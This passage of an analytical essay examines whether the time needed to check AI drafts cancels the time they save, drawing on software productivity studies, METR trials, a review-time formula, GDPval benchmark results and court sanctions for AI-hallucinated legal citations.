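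| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The effects of all the tools, including agents that work unattended, added up to increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases.

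Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. If the amount of code coming into a stage grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the output of the stage grows by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on incoming code rather than human effort, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. The paper's estimate of σ is 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If we set θ to one half for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by only 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up. The model also has a term for how much AI output each unit of review effort can clear. If that number is low, premise 4 is true in software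 as well.

These figures come from public projects on GitHub, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Some of the increase may also reflect timing, because developers tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. As a check on this, developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, which is the most that busy periods could explain by the study's estimate. That is small next to the 109% rise in commits, but busy periods could account for a fair part of the 20% rise in releases.

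More releases may not mean more value either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four.

Releasing software takes more than writing and checking code. Somebody also has to decide what to build and whether customers will want it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes were slowing teams down long before AI. It also cites data on 28 million runs of the automated pipelines that build and test code. Activity on work in progress was high, but throughput on the main copies of the code was flat or falling. Where coding has become very fast, though, checking does seem to be the remaining constraint. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, said in June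 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

### METR's trials of time saved

The best-known evidence against large gains in software is now mostly of historical interest. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 issues in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose for each issue whether the developer could use AI. Issues took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the developers overestimated how much AI had helped them by about 40 percentage points. Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that developers had spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to fit the project, as well as writing prompts and waiting for results.

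Lijo reanalysed the data and found an average slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is calculated, but AI could still have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the issues. The range is so wide because developers did each issue only once, either with or without AI, so nobody can know how long it would have taken the other way.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include zero.

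METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates. A participant in the first trial also admits, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, to holding back important or daunting tasks.

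In May 2026 METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question, while the median for speed was 3 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have done, such as making an attractive dashboard for a project that didn't really need one. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because of the overestimates in its first trial. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group.

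Together, the trials suggest that checking and repairing AI code cancelled out the time it saved expert developers in early 2025, but probably no longer did a year later. Tests and compilers were much the same in both years, but the quality of the models and the way developers used them had changed. The availability of automatic checks therefore can't fully explain the gains in software.

### Differences in kind and in degree

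Software differs in kind from most other office work because it can be run. A test of a discount function runs the same code that customers will use, and can do so a thousand times without charging anybody. If a fault gets through, an engineer can often restore the previous version. A lawyer cannot test a brief this way before filing it, or restore the previous version afterward. Agents can also run code at every step, which lets them fix many of their own mistakes before a person sees the work.

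The remaining differences are of degree. Skilled people must judge whether the code does what the business wanted, whether colleagues will be able to change it in five years and whether a determined attacker could abuse it, much as they must judge the wording of a contract. The amount of judgement needed varies widely within software. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that someone who codes alone on a project nobody uses yet faces a different problem from a team that looks after a decade-old application. He and colleagues found a similar difference inside a single company, where adopting AI raised developers' output of pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12%, which was not statistically significant, in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason.

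Premise 2 is therefore about half right. Machines check whether code runs and whether it meets the expectations people have written down, and people check most of the rest, or increasingly leave it to other AI tools. This weakens the contrast between software and other fields that the argument depends on. Programmers are the heaviest users of language models even though a skilled person still has to read much of the code, so the need for a human check can't by itself make AI useless in a field. But even with compilers, tests and years of practice at reviewing, the firms in Chen and Stratton's data turned a 30% increase in code into at most a 12% increase in finished work. Fields with fewer automatic checks may lose even more of their gain, unless their documents are quicker to review than code.

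## When checking cancels the time saved

Whether a field outside software keeps its gain depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how long the mistakes take to find and how much harm a missed one does. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo combines these quantities in a formula that can be used to work out when premise 4 is true. It covers any job in which a model writes a draft and a person checks and repairs it, such as writing the analyst's one-page brief, which takes ninety minutes by hand.

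### A formula for assisted time

A worker who uses a model spends, on average, this many minutes on the job:

assisted time = P + L + V + q · s(V) · R

- P is the time the worker needs to write the request.
- L is the time the worker waits for the draft.
- V is the review time.
- q is the error rate, the share of drafts that contain a mistake.
- s(V) is the chance that V minutes of checking will find the mistake, if there is one.
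- R is the time it takes to repair a mistake the worker has found.

The last term is the average repair time per job. If 30% of drafts contain a mistake and the worker finds 90% of these mistakes, the worker repairs 27% of drafts. At ten minutes each, repairs add 2.7 minutes to the average job.

The formula for assisted time doesn't include H, the time the job takes by hand, or c, the minutes of work an escaped error creates for whoever has to deal with it later. It excludes c because that work comes after the worker has handed the job over.

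For s(V), Lijo uses a law from search theory, which a US Navy research group set out in 1946:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake when there is one. The law describes a worker who searches steadily with no idea where the mistake is. The chance of finding it is the same in every minute of searching, so the chance of still having missed it shrinks by the same proportion each minute. The chance of having found it is 63% after κ minutes, 86% after 2κ minutes and 95% after 3κ minutes, but it never quite reaches 100%.

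Repair time can't be negative, so the assisted time is at least P + L + V. The speed-up, H divided by the assisted time, therefore can't exceed H/(P + L + V). If the analyst spends six minutes making the request and waiting for the draft, then 24 minutes checking it, the job can go at most three times as fast as by hand, even if every draft is perfect.

### How long a sensible worker checks

A worker who wants to waste as little time as possible, counting other people's time as well, can ask what the first minute of checking is worth. A share q of drafts contains a mistake, and a minute's search finds about one in κ of those mistakes. Finding one saves c − R minutes, because the worker spends R on the repair and nobody has to spend c later. The first minute therefore saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. That is more than the minute it costs only if q is higher than

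q† = κ/(c − R)

If the model is wrong less often than q† (read "q-dagger"), checking costs more than the mistakes it would catch. If the model is wrong more often, the worker should start checking and go on for as long as the next minute still pays. Meanwhile the chance that the draft contains a mistake the worker hasn't found falls from q towards zero. The worker should stop when it reaches q†, which happens after

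V = κ · ln(q/q†)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Everyone who follows this rule stops checking at the same point, so as long as the model's error rate is above q†, a share q† of the finished jobs contains a mistake. In that range, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 2.3κ minutes of checking but doesn't reduce the share of finished jobs with mistakes. That share falls only once the error rate is below q†, when the worker can stop checking.

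### The ninety-minute brief

Suppose an analyst spends six minutes requesting a draft from the model and waiting for it, and ten minutes repairing a draft that is wrong. A wrong figure that reaches the client takes ten hours to correct. The model's drafts are wrong 30% of the time, and the analyst's own briefs never are. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the brief consists of figures from companies' filings, a wrong one is easy to find, so κ might be 5 minutes.

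1. Checking pays above an error rate of 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.
2. The best checking time is 5 × ln(30/0.85), which is 17.8 minutes.
3. The analyst finds the mistake in 29.15% of drafts, and at ten minutes each the repairs average 2.9 minutes.
4. The time on the clock is 6 + 17.8 + 2.9, or 26.7 minutes.
5. A mistake escapes in 0.85% of briefs, and at 600 minutes each this averages 5.1 minutes.
6. The total is 31.8 minutes, about a third of the time the job takes by hand.

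Now suppose the brief is about whether one of the companies is a good investment, and a flaw in the reasoning takes an average of 40 minutes to find. The threshold q† rises to 40/590, or 6.8%, and the best checking time rises to 59.5 minutes. With repairs, the analyst spends 67.8 minutes, still less than the ninety it takes by hand. But 6.8% of the briefs go out with a mistake, which adds an average of 40.7 minutes per brief. The total of 108.5 minutes is worse than working by hand.

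If the model's error rate falls to 10%, the same steps give 24.3 minutes for easy checking and 62.5 for hard checking.

| Minutes per brief | Easy checking, q = 30% | Hard checking, q = 30% | Easy checking, q = 10% | Hard checking, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and wait | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Checking | 17.8 | 59.5 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Repairs | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Escaped errors | 5.1 | 40.7 | 5.1 | 40.7 |
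| Total | 31.8 | 108.5 | 24.3 | 62.5 |

The same model, at the same error rate, thus saves an hour on one brief and wastes eighteen minutes on the other. With a 30% error rate, the model stops saving time when κ passes about 29 minutes, roughly a third of the time the job takes by hand. The model can be useless even if Premise 4 isn't literally true, because errors that escape checking do harm on top of the time spent checking. But hard checking doesn't make a model permanently useless, since once the error rate drops below about 19%, the model saves time even on the investment brief.

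The result for the investment brief also depends heavily on the assumption that people make no mistakes. If 5% of the analyst's own briefs contained an equally serious flaw, working by hand would take 120 minutes once those flaws were counted, longer than using the model. The two methods would take the same time if about 3% of the analyst's briefs were flawed, which doesn't seem high for a judgement about an investment.

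### The break-even error cost

These totals depend heavily on the 600 minutes assumed for each escaped error. People will disagree about that figure, because a wrong number in a board paper does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide. Lijo therefore suggests reporting the break-even error cost. For a tool that saves time but lets through more errors, this is the number of minutes an escaped error can take up before the tool stops saving time overall. It is the minutes saved per job divided by the extra escaped errors per job. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per job and lets through three extra errors per hundred jobs breaks even at 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per error.

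In the hard case with a 30% error rate, the analyst saves 22.2 minutes per brief but lets through 0.068 extra errors. At that level of checking, using the model saves time overall if each extra error takes less than about 327 minutes, or roughly five and a half hours, to fix. In the easy case, the threshold is about 124 hours.

A firm can calculate the break-even cost without relying on κ or search theory. It has to time the job with and without the tool, then have someone check the finished work for mistakes without knowing which group produced it. Few studies have done both. Lijo applied the method to a well-known experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. The break-even cost was about 48 minutes, so using the tool was worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation to a client did less damage than losing 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

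### Why over-trust looks fast

Over-trust means believing a model is wrong less often than it is, and so checking too little. Suppose the analyst thinks the error rate is 3% when it is 30%. In the easy case, the analyst checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and finishes in about 14.5 minutes, 12 minutes sooner than a colleague who knows the true rate. But mistakes escape in 8.5% of the analyst's briefs, ten times as many as in the colleague's. Counting the losses from those mistakes, the total per brief doubles to about 65 minutes.

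The hard case is worse. The analyst believes the error rate is 3%, below the 6.8% at which checking becomes worthwhile, and so doesn't check at all. Each brief takes six minutes instead of ninety, a fifteenfold speed-up, but nearly a third of the briefs are wrong. Including the time lost to errors, the average is 186 minutes per brief. A manager who only timed the work would conclude that this analyst is the best in the department. Lijo found the same pattern in an experiment where an AI reviewer that had been given a false error rate worked faster and did worse.

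Trusting the model too little does less harm than trusting it too much. An analyst who treats a 3% error rate as 30% in the easy case checks for too long but also catches more errors, and loses about seven minutes per brief. Overrating the model by the same factor loses the analyst 33.5 minutes.

### When review can stop

Under the formula, a firm should stop reviewing drafts once the model's error rate is below q†. But nobody knows that rate for a particular firm's briefs, so the firm has to estimate it by checking drafts thoroughly and counting the bad ones.

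If the true error rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q†, a worker needs a run of clean drafts long enough that it would have at most a 5% chance of happening if the rate were q†. Solving (1 − q†)^k = 0.05 gives k of about 3/q†. In the easy case, where q† is 0.85%, the worker needs 352 clean drafts in a row. In the hard case q† is higher, so 43 are enough.

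Work that is hard to check doesn't take less time to certify, though, because each of the 43 drafts takes longer to check. If the worker spends 3κ minutes on every draft, enough to find 95% of mistakes, the total is about (3/q†) × 3κ minutes, which simplifies to 9(c − R) and so doesn't depend on κ. Both cases need about 88 hours of checking, and the time a firm must spend before it can stop checking grows in proportion to the cost of a mistake.

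Good models can also fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 0.2%, about a quarter of what the easy case allows, would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about half the time. The result also applies only to that kind of task, and presumably only to that model, so a firm that switches to a new release has to repeat the test. In Lijo's experiment, all 140 AI drafts of short briefs built from company filings, the kind of work in the easy case, were clean. That suggests the error rate on such work may now be far below 30%, but it establishes only that the rate is below about 2.1%, which is too high for an analyst who needs 0.85%.

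### Where the formulas fail

Lijo derives the formulas from five assumptions:

1. A draft contains at most one mistake that matters.
2. Checking follows the search law, with the same chance of success every minute.
3. A repaired draft has no faults left.
4. The worker chooses the checking time that minimises total minutes, including the cost of escaped errors.
5. The worker settles on a checking time beforehand and reads the whole draft, instead of stopping at the first mistake.

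The search law suits a hunt for something that could be anywhere, such as a missing exception in a contract, but not a list of nine figures, because a worker who has looked up all nine has nothing left to find. It also fails when the checker can't recognize the error. Someone who doesn't know that a court has overruled a case may read the paragraph citing it for an hour and see nothing wrong. Lijo tried two other detection curves and found that the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held and that the share of escaped errors changed with the model's error rate. The finding on over-trust still held, since the over-trusting worker was never slower or more accurate in any of 12 comparisons.

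Dropping the fifth assumption has a smaller effect. If the worker stops at the first mistake, the share of escaped errors in the easy case rises slightly as models improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are.

The fourth assumption is probably the least realistic, because the person who checks is often not the person who bears the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the analyst bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes. The threshold in the easy case rises from 0.85% to 10%, and the analyst checks for 5.5 minutes and lets a mistake through in one brief out of ten, despite knowing the error rate exactly. The formula also treats ten small mishaps as equal to one disaster ten times as large, but a law firm worried about its licence to practise would consider the disaster worse. It leaves out false alarms too, in which a checker changes something that was right.

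### What GDPval measured

GDPval, a benchmark of office work that OpenAI released in September 2025, provides real figures for H, L and V. It covers 44 occupations, the mainly digital ones with the highest total earnings in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned pieces of their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

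For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional, and judged which was better or whether they tied. Each comparison took over an hour, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Because experts often disagree about whether a draft is good enough, an error rate for such work is less clearly defined than q in the formula.

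On these 220 tasks, the professionals took 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 took about 4.5, which makes GPT-5 about 90 times faster. OpenAI's announcement said that leading models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". These figures leave out the time an expert would spend checking the draft.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when the expert does look. Graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a product the first time they saw a task, and the calculation uses this as the review time. GPT-5's product was good enough in 39% of cases. In the other 61%, the expert discards the draft and does the job by hand. The average time is then

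4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

and 404/360 is a speed-up of 1.12 times. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed-up is 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, trying the model once made the expert slower than never using it.

GPT-5's 39% probably includes ties, although the paper's formula defines it as the share of model products that graders rated better than the human's. The OpenAI chart reproduced in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* shows 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and according to the paper's text, Claude's figure includes ties.

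Most failures also don't need a complete redo. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losing products, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings they preferred the model's version. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Lijo therefore varies the time needed to fix a failure from zero to that of a complete redo, which gives a speed-up of between 1.12 and 3.56 times. If the expert redoes only the bad and catastrophic products, about 18% of all products, and uses the rest, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of 2.2 times.

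Premise 4 is false for the average GDPval task, because checking took 27% as long as doing the work. GPT-5's speed-up stayed close to one because of its failure rate. Redoing rejected work took 246 of the 360 minutes, while review took 109. So premise 1 was the one that limited the time saved in 2025, and better models can change it.

Review in an office could take less than 109 minutes, because the person who asked for the work wouldn't have to read two products or learn an unfamiliar task. It could also take longer, because the graders were ranking the products and wouldn't have to answer for a mistake they missed. The calculation also assumes that review finds every problem. Graders cited factual errors in only 2.2% of all GPT-5's products, compared with 5.4% for omitted content and 5.1% for broken formatting. This may mean that factual errors were rare, but a wrong number is also much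 harder to notice than a missing section.

About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, which the researchers define as harmful or dangerously wrong. That is roughly one in 55 of everything it produced. At 109 minutes per review, experts would spend about 100 hours reviewing for each catastrophic failure they caught. That is worth the time if the failure is a wrong diagnosis, but perhaps not if it is a rude reply to a customer. The paper's speed and cost figures don't include the damage such mistakes cause.

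The tasks are also tidier than real work, and Epoch AI describes them as well specified because each request comes with the full context. When GDPval cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out more for itself, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, somebody has to supply the missing context, and the time that takes is part of P, which GDPval's calculation leaves out. If explaining the job to the model took thirty minutes longer than getting started by hand, the maximum speed-up would drop from 3.56 to 2.8.

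### GDPval scores since GPT-5

The 39% is out of date. According to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% in December 2025, and the news site Aigazine gives 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both figures count ties. On this measure, the models went in a few months from losing most comparisons with experienced professionals to winning or tying most of them.

OpenAI has published less about GDPval since then. The long score tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch page, include no GDPval result. The company still uses the benchmark, though. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI published in December, found that business use of its strongest models grew faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) puts the correlation at 0.34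 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

Scores on newer tests of professional work depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, where agents do jobs of several hours in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the leading model scores 75.5%. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* in early November that the best model scored 12% on the high-value fields they test. They think choosing tasks by share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. None of these scores can be used as q, because each depends on how strictly the benchmark's designers grade. But together with Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee, the scores suggest that drafts of difficult work still fail often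 enough to need checking.

### Better models with the same review time

If review still takes 109 minutes and drafting 4.5 minutes, GDPval's one-try calculation gives the following results as more drafts become good enough.

| Drafts good enough | Minutes per task | Speed-up | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 | 30% |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | 231 | 1.75 | 47% |
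| 90% | 154 | 2.6 | 71% |
| 100% | 113.5 | 3.56 | 96% |

Better models clearly help, but even a perfect one would save less than three quarters of the expert's time. The argument that checking holds back fields other than coding was a poor description of GPT-5 but is more accurate for better models.

When fewer than about 73% of drafts are good enough, redoing the failures takes more time than review, so a developer gains most by reducing failures. Above that threshold, review takes more time, and cutting review time by a tenth helps more than cutting failures by a tenth. GPT-5.2 was already close to the threshold a year ago. If every draft were good enough, halving the review time would raise the speed-up from 3.56 to about 6.8.

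Newer models may also spend longer on a job. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of using computer programs, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a GDPval draft took 40 minutes and the expert did nothing else while waiting, the ceiling would fall to 2.7. Most people would do something else in the meantime, so L matters less than its size suggests, although switching between jobs also slows people down.

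A sensible worker would spend less time checking as the error rate falls. By Lijo's rule, the analyst in the easy case should check for 17.8 minutes at an error rate of 30%, 12.3 minutes at 10% and less than a minute at 1%. If mistakes are expensive enough that the worker still checks at 99.9% accuracy, going from 99% to 99.9% saves the same 2.3κ minutes as going from 90% to 99%, although it looks like a much smaller step on a benchmark.

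The rule treats κ as a constant, but it may vary. A model that indicates which of its answers are uncertain makes checking easier, because the worker can see where to look. On a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor. But better models also make fewer obvious mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may take longer to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain where the newest models fall short of people, which makes their shortcomings harder to describe. Shortcomings that are hard to describe are probably also slow to find.

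For the ninety-minute brief, a better model that lowers the error rate from 30% to 10% cuts the total time from 32 minutes to 24 if κ stays at 5 minutes. If the remaining mistakes are harder to find and κ rises to 8.4 minutes, the total is back to 32. If κ rises to 40 minutes, the brief takes about 63 minutes, about twice as long as with the worse model.

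## Checking legal research and court filings

Lawyers check AI-written work under stricter rules than people in most professions, and judges publicly point out their failures. Court filings are therefore a good test of premise 4, the claim that checking takes nearly as much work as doing the job unaided.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a brief, the written argument that one side gives the judge. The brief cites authorities, mostly earlier court decisions and statutes. Before filing it, the lawyer needs to know that every authority exists, that the quotations are accurate, that each case supports the point it is cited for and is still good law (no later court or legislature has overturned it), and that no important decision favoring the other side is missing.

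### The five checks

Whether a cited case exists is the easiest thing to check, because a program can look up the citation in a database and compare the case names. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well language models do this check and the next two. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by models, most of them wrong. Every model except the smallest found more than 80% of the invented cases and of the citations that belonged to a different case.

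Failing to find a case is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In the test, 132 genuine citations returned nothing from CourtListener, the free database that the models searched. Gemini 2.5 Flash called about two thirds of these fake, and GPT-5 called a quarter fake. People have the same difficulty. One lawyer, commenting on Slaw's critique of Yuvaraj, points out that it can take quite a while to be sure that a case doesn't exist.

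A program can check a quotation by searching the text of the decision. GPT-5 caught 95% of the quotations in which the researchers had swapped a word or two. It caught only 53% of the wrong page references, largely because the page numbers of many decisions are available only in Westlaw and Lexis, the two big subscription databases.

Someone has to read a case to know whether it supports the point it is cited for. For example, a brief might cite a decision for the rule that a landlord must give thirty days' notice, when the decision mentions thirty days only in describing an argument the court rejected. A database lookup would not catch this error. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may also miss this kind of error, because the case comes from a related area of law.

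GPT-5 caught 83% of the misrepresented cases in the test, but only 41% of its warnings were right. Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, missed 37% of the errors, but 76% of its warnings were right. A lawyer who used either would have to check every warning and still couldn't rely on the citations it didn't flag. Real briefs would probably produce a larger share of false alarms, since most have fewer errors than the test excerpts. They are also much longer. The typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

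For the fourth check, the subscription databases attach a warning to decisions that later courts have overruled or criticised, but CourtListener does not. Even with a warning, the lawyer has to read the later decision, because it may have overturned the case on a different point from the one the lawyer is citing it for. Fake citations have also made the databases a little less reliable, because judges repeat the invented case names when they rebuke the people who used them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that Lexis is adding to such decisions to warn readers about the fake citations.

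A missing authority is the hardest error to find. As *From Process to Evidence* points out, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. A New York judge has called this a major problem with AI-generated filings, which often omit binding decisions from the state's own appeal courts. American ethics rules require lawyers to tell the judge about a binding decision that they know goes directly against their client, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. A lawyer who left the research to a model may not know that such a decision exists.

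Premise 4 is therefore false for the first two checks and close to true for the last, at least as far as research goes.

### The duty to check

Lawyers can't simply skip the slow checks. The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It advises lawyers to understand reasonably well what a tool can and can't do, and to verify its output as much as the tool and the task require. It says they may check less when the tool is made for legal work, particularly if their own experience gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's bar has adopted that passage word for word, but an article in the National Law Review calls the passage wrong.

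The passage roughly matches Lijo's formula, which recommends checking less as the error rate falls. But a lawyer has to know the error rate to apply it. *From Process to Evidence* argues that nobody has gathered evidence of that rate, and that a lawyer's own experience can mislead. A tool that has summarised short documents well for months may do badly at building an argument from long ones.

Since June 2026, judges in New York can adopt a model rule that requires everyone who files a document written with AI, including people without a lawyer, to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented authorities. By signing the document, they certify that they have done so. Florida's rules now also require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that their citations are accurate.

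The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases. In the first, a barrister cited cases that didn't exist, but denied having used AI. The law centre that had hired her, a small charity, did not normally check whether a barrister's authorities were genuine. According to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), the court found her conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but didn't start them, partly because she was junior and her regulator was already looking into the matter. In the second case, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done partly with AI tools, and the court referred him to his regulator.

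Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* quotes the judges as saying that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands this duty.

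### Sanctions since Mata v. Avianca

The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they handed in supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, notes that the judge punished them for standing by the fakes as well as for the original mistake.

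Penalties have since become heavier, though they vary widely. In June 2026 a Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered a higher amount. In August a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). In September a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

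In other recent filings, lawyers cite real cases but get their content wrong. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who led the AI oversight group at his firm, which had adopted rules on AI use and trained over 200 people. After learning that the quotations in his filing didn't exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, which had already remarked in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes and misstatements of the law. We would expect these errors to remain if lawyers are catching invented cases before they file, since a database lookup finds only the invented ones.

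Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October about two thirds of the cases came from the United States, where court records are easier to search. A British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases that month, including suspected ones.

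The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, but some of it may only reflect the time it takes him to find cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise a little as he finds more cases.

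Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. *From Process to Evidence* cites an estimate that about 18% of federal civil complaints now contain text that a detector attributes to AI, up from 1% in 2023. Detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is even roughly right, 2,334 cases worldwide is a small number. However, the count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and a misdescribed case is much easier to overlook than an invented one.

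When a lawyer doesn't check the citations in a filing, opposing lawyers or the judge's staff have to do it instead. In one New York foreclosure appeal, the bank's lawyer found six fake cases in the opening brief, and the appeal papers turned out to contain 23 in all (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*). Some courts now expect opposing lawyers to check. In a California case, the court refused to award sanctions to a side that hadn't noticed the fake citations until the court raised them (UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*).

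Sanctions put part of that cost back on the person who should have checked. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that checking survives in law because sanctions make it more expensive to skip than to do. That is probably true of most law firms, but less true of people who represent themselves, who account for a growing share of the cases, according to Liu and colleagues. Many of them don't know that a model can invent a case, and few can afford Westlaw or Lexis.

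### How often legal tools are wrong

The best-known error rates come from early models. In one study, general-purpose models got between 58% and 82% of questions about case law wrong. Companies such as Westlaw and Lexis responded with tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of legal sources and gives the model the results to write from. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested the leading products and found that these gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. They published the result in 2025, but the tools they tested are now about two years old.

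Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, and looked up all of the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. The share that were fake or belonged to another case fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

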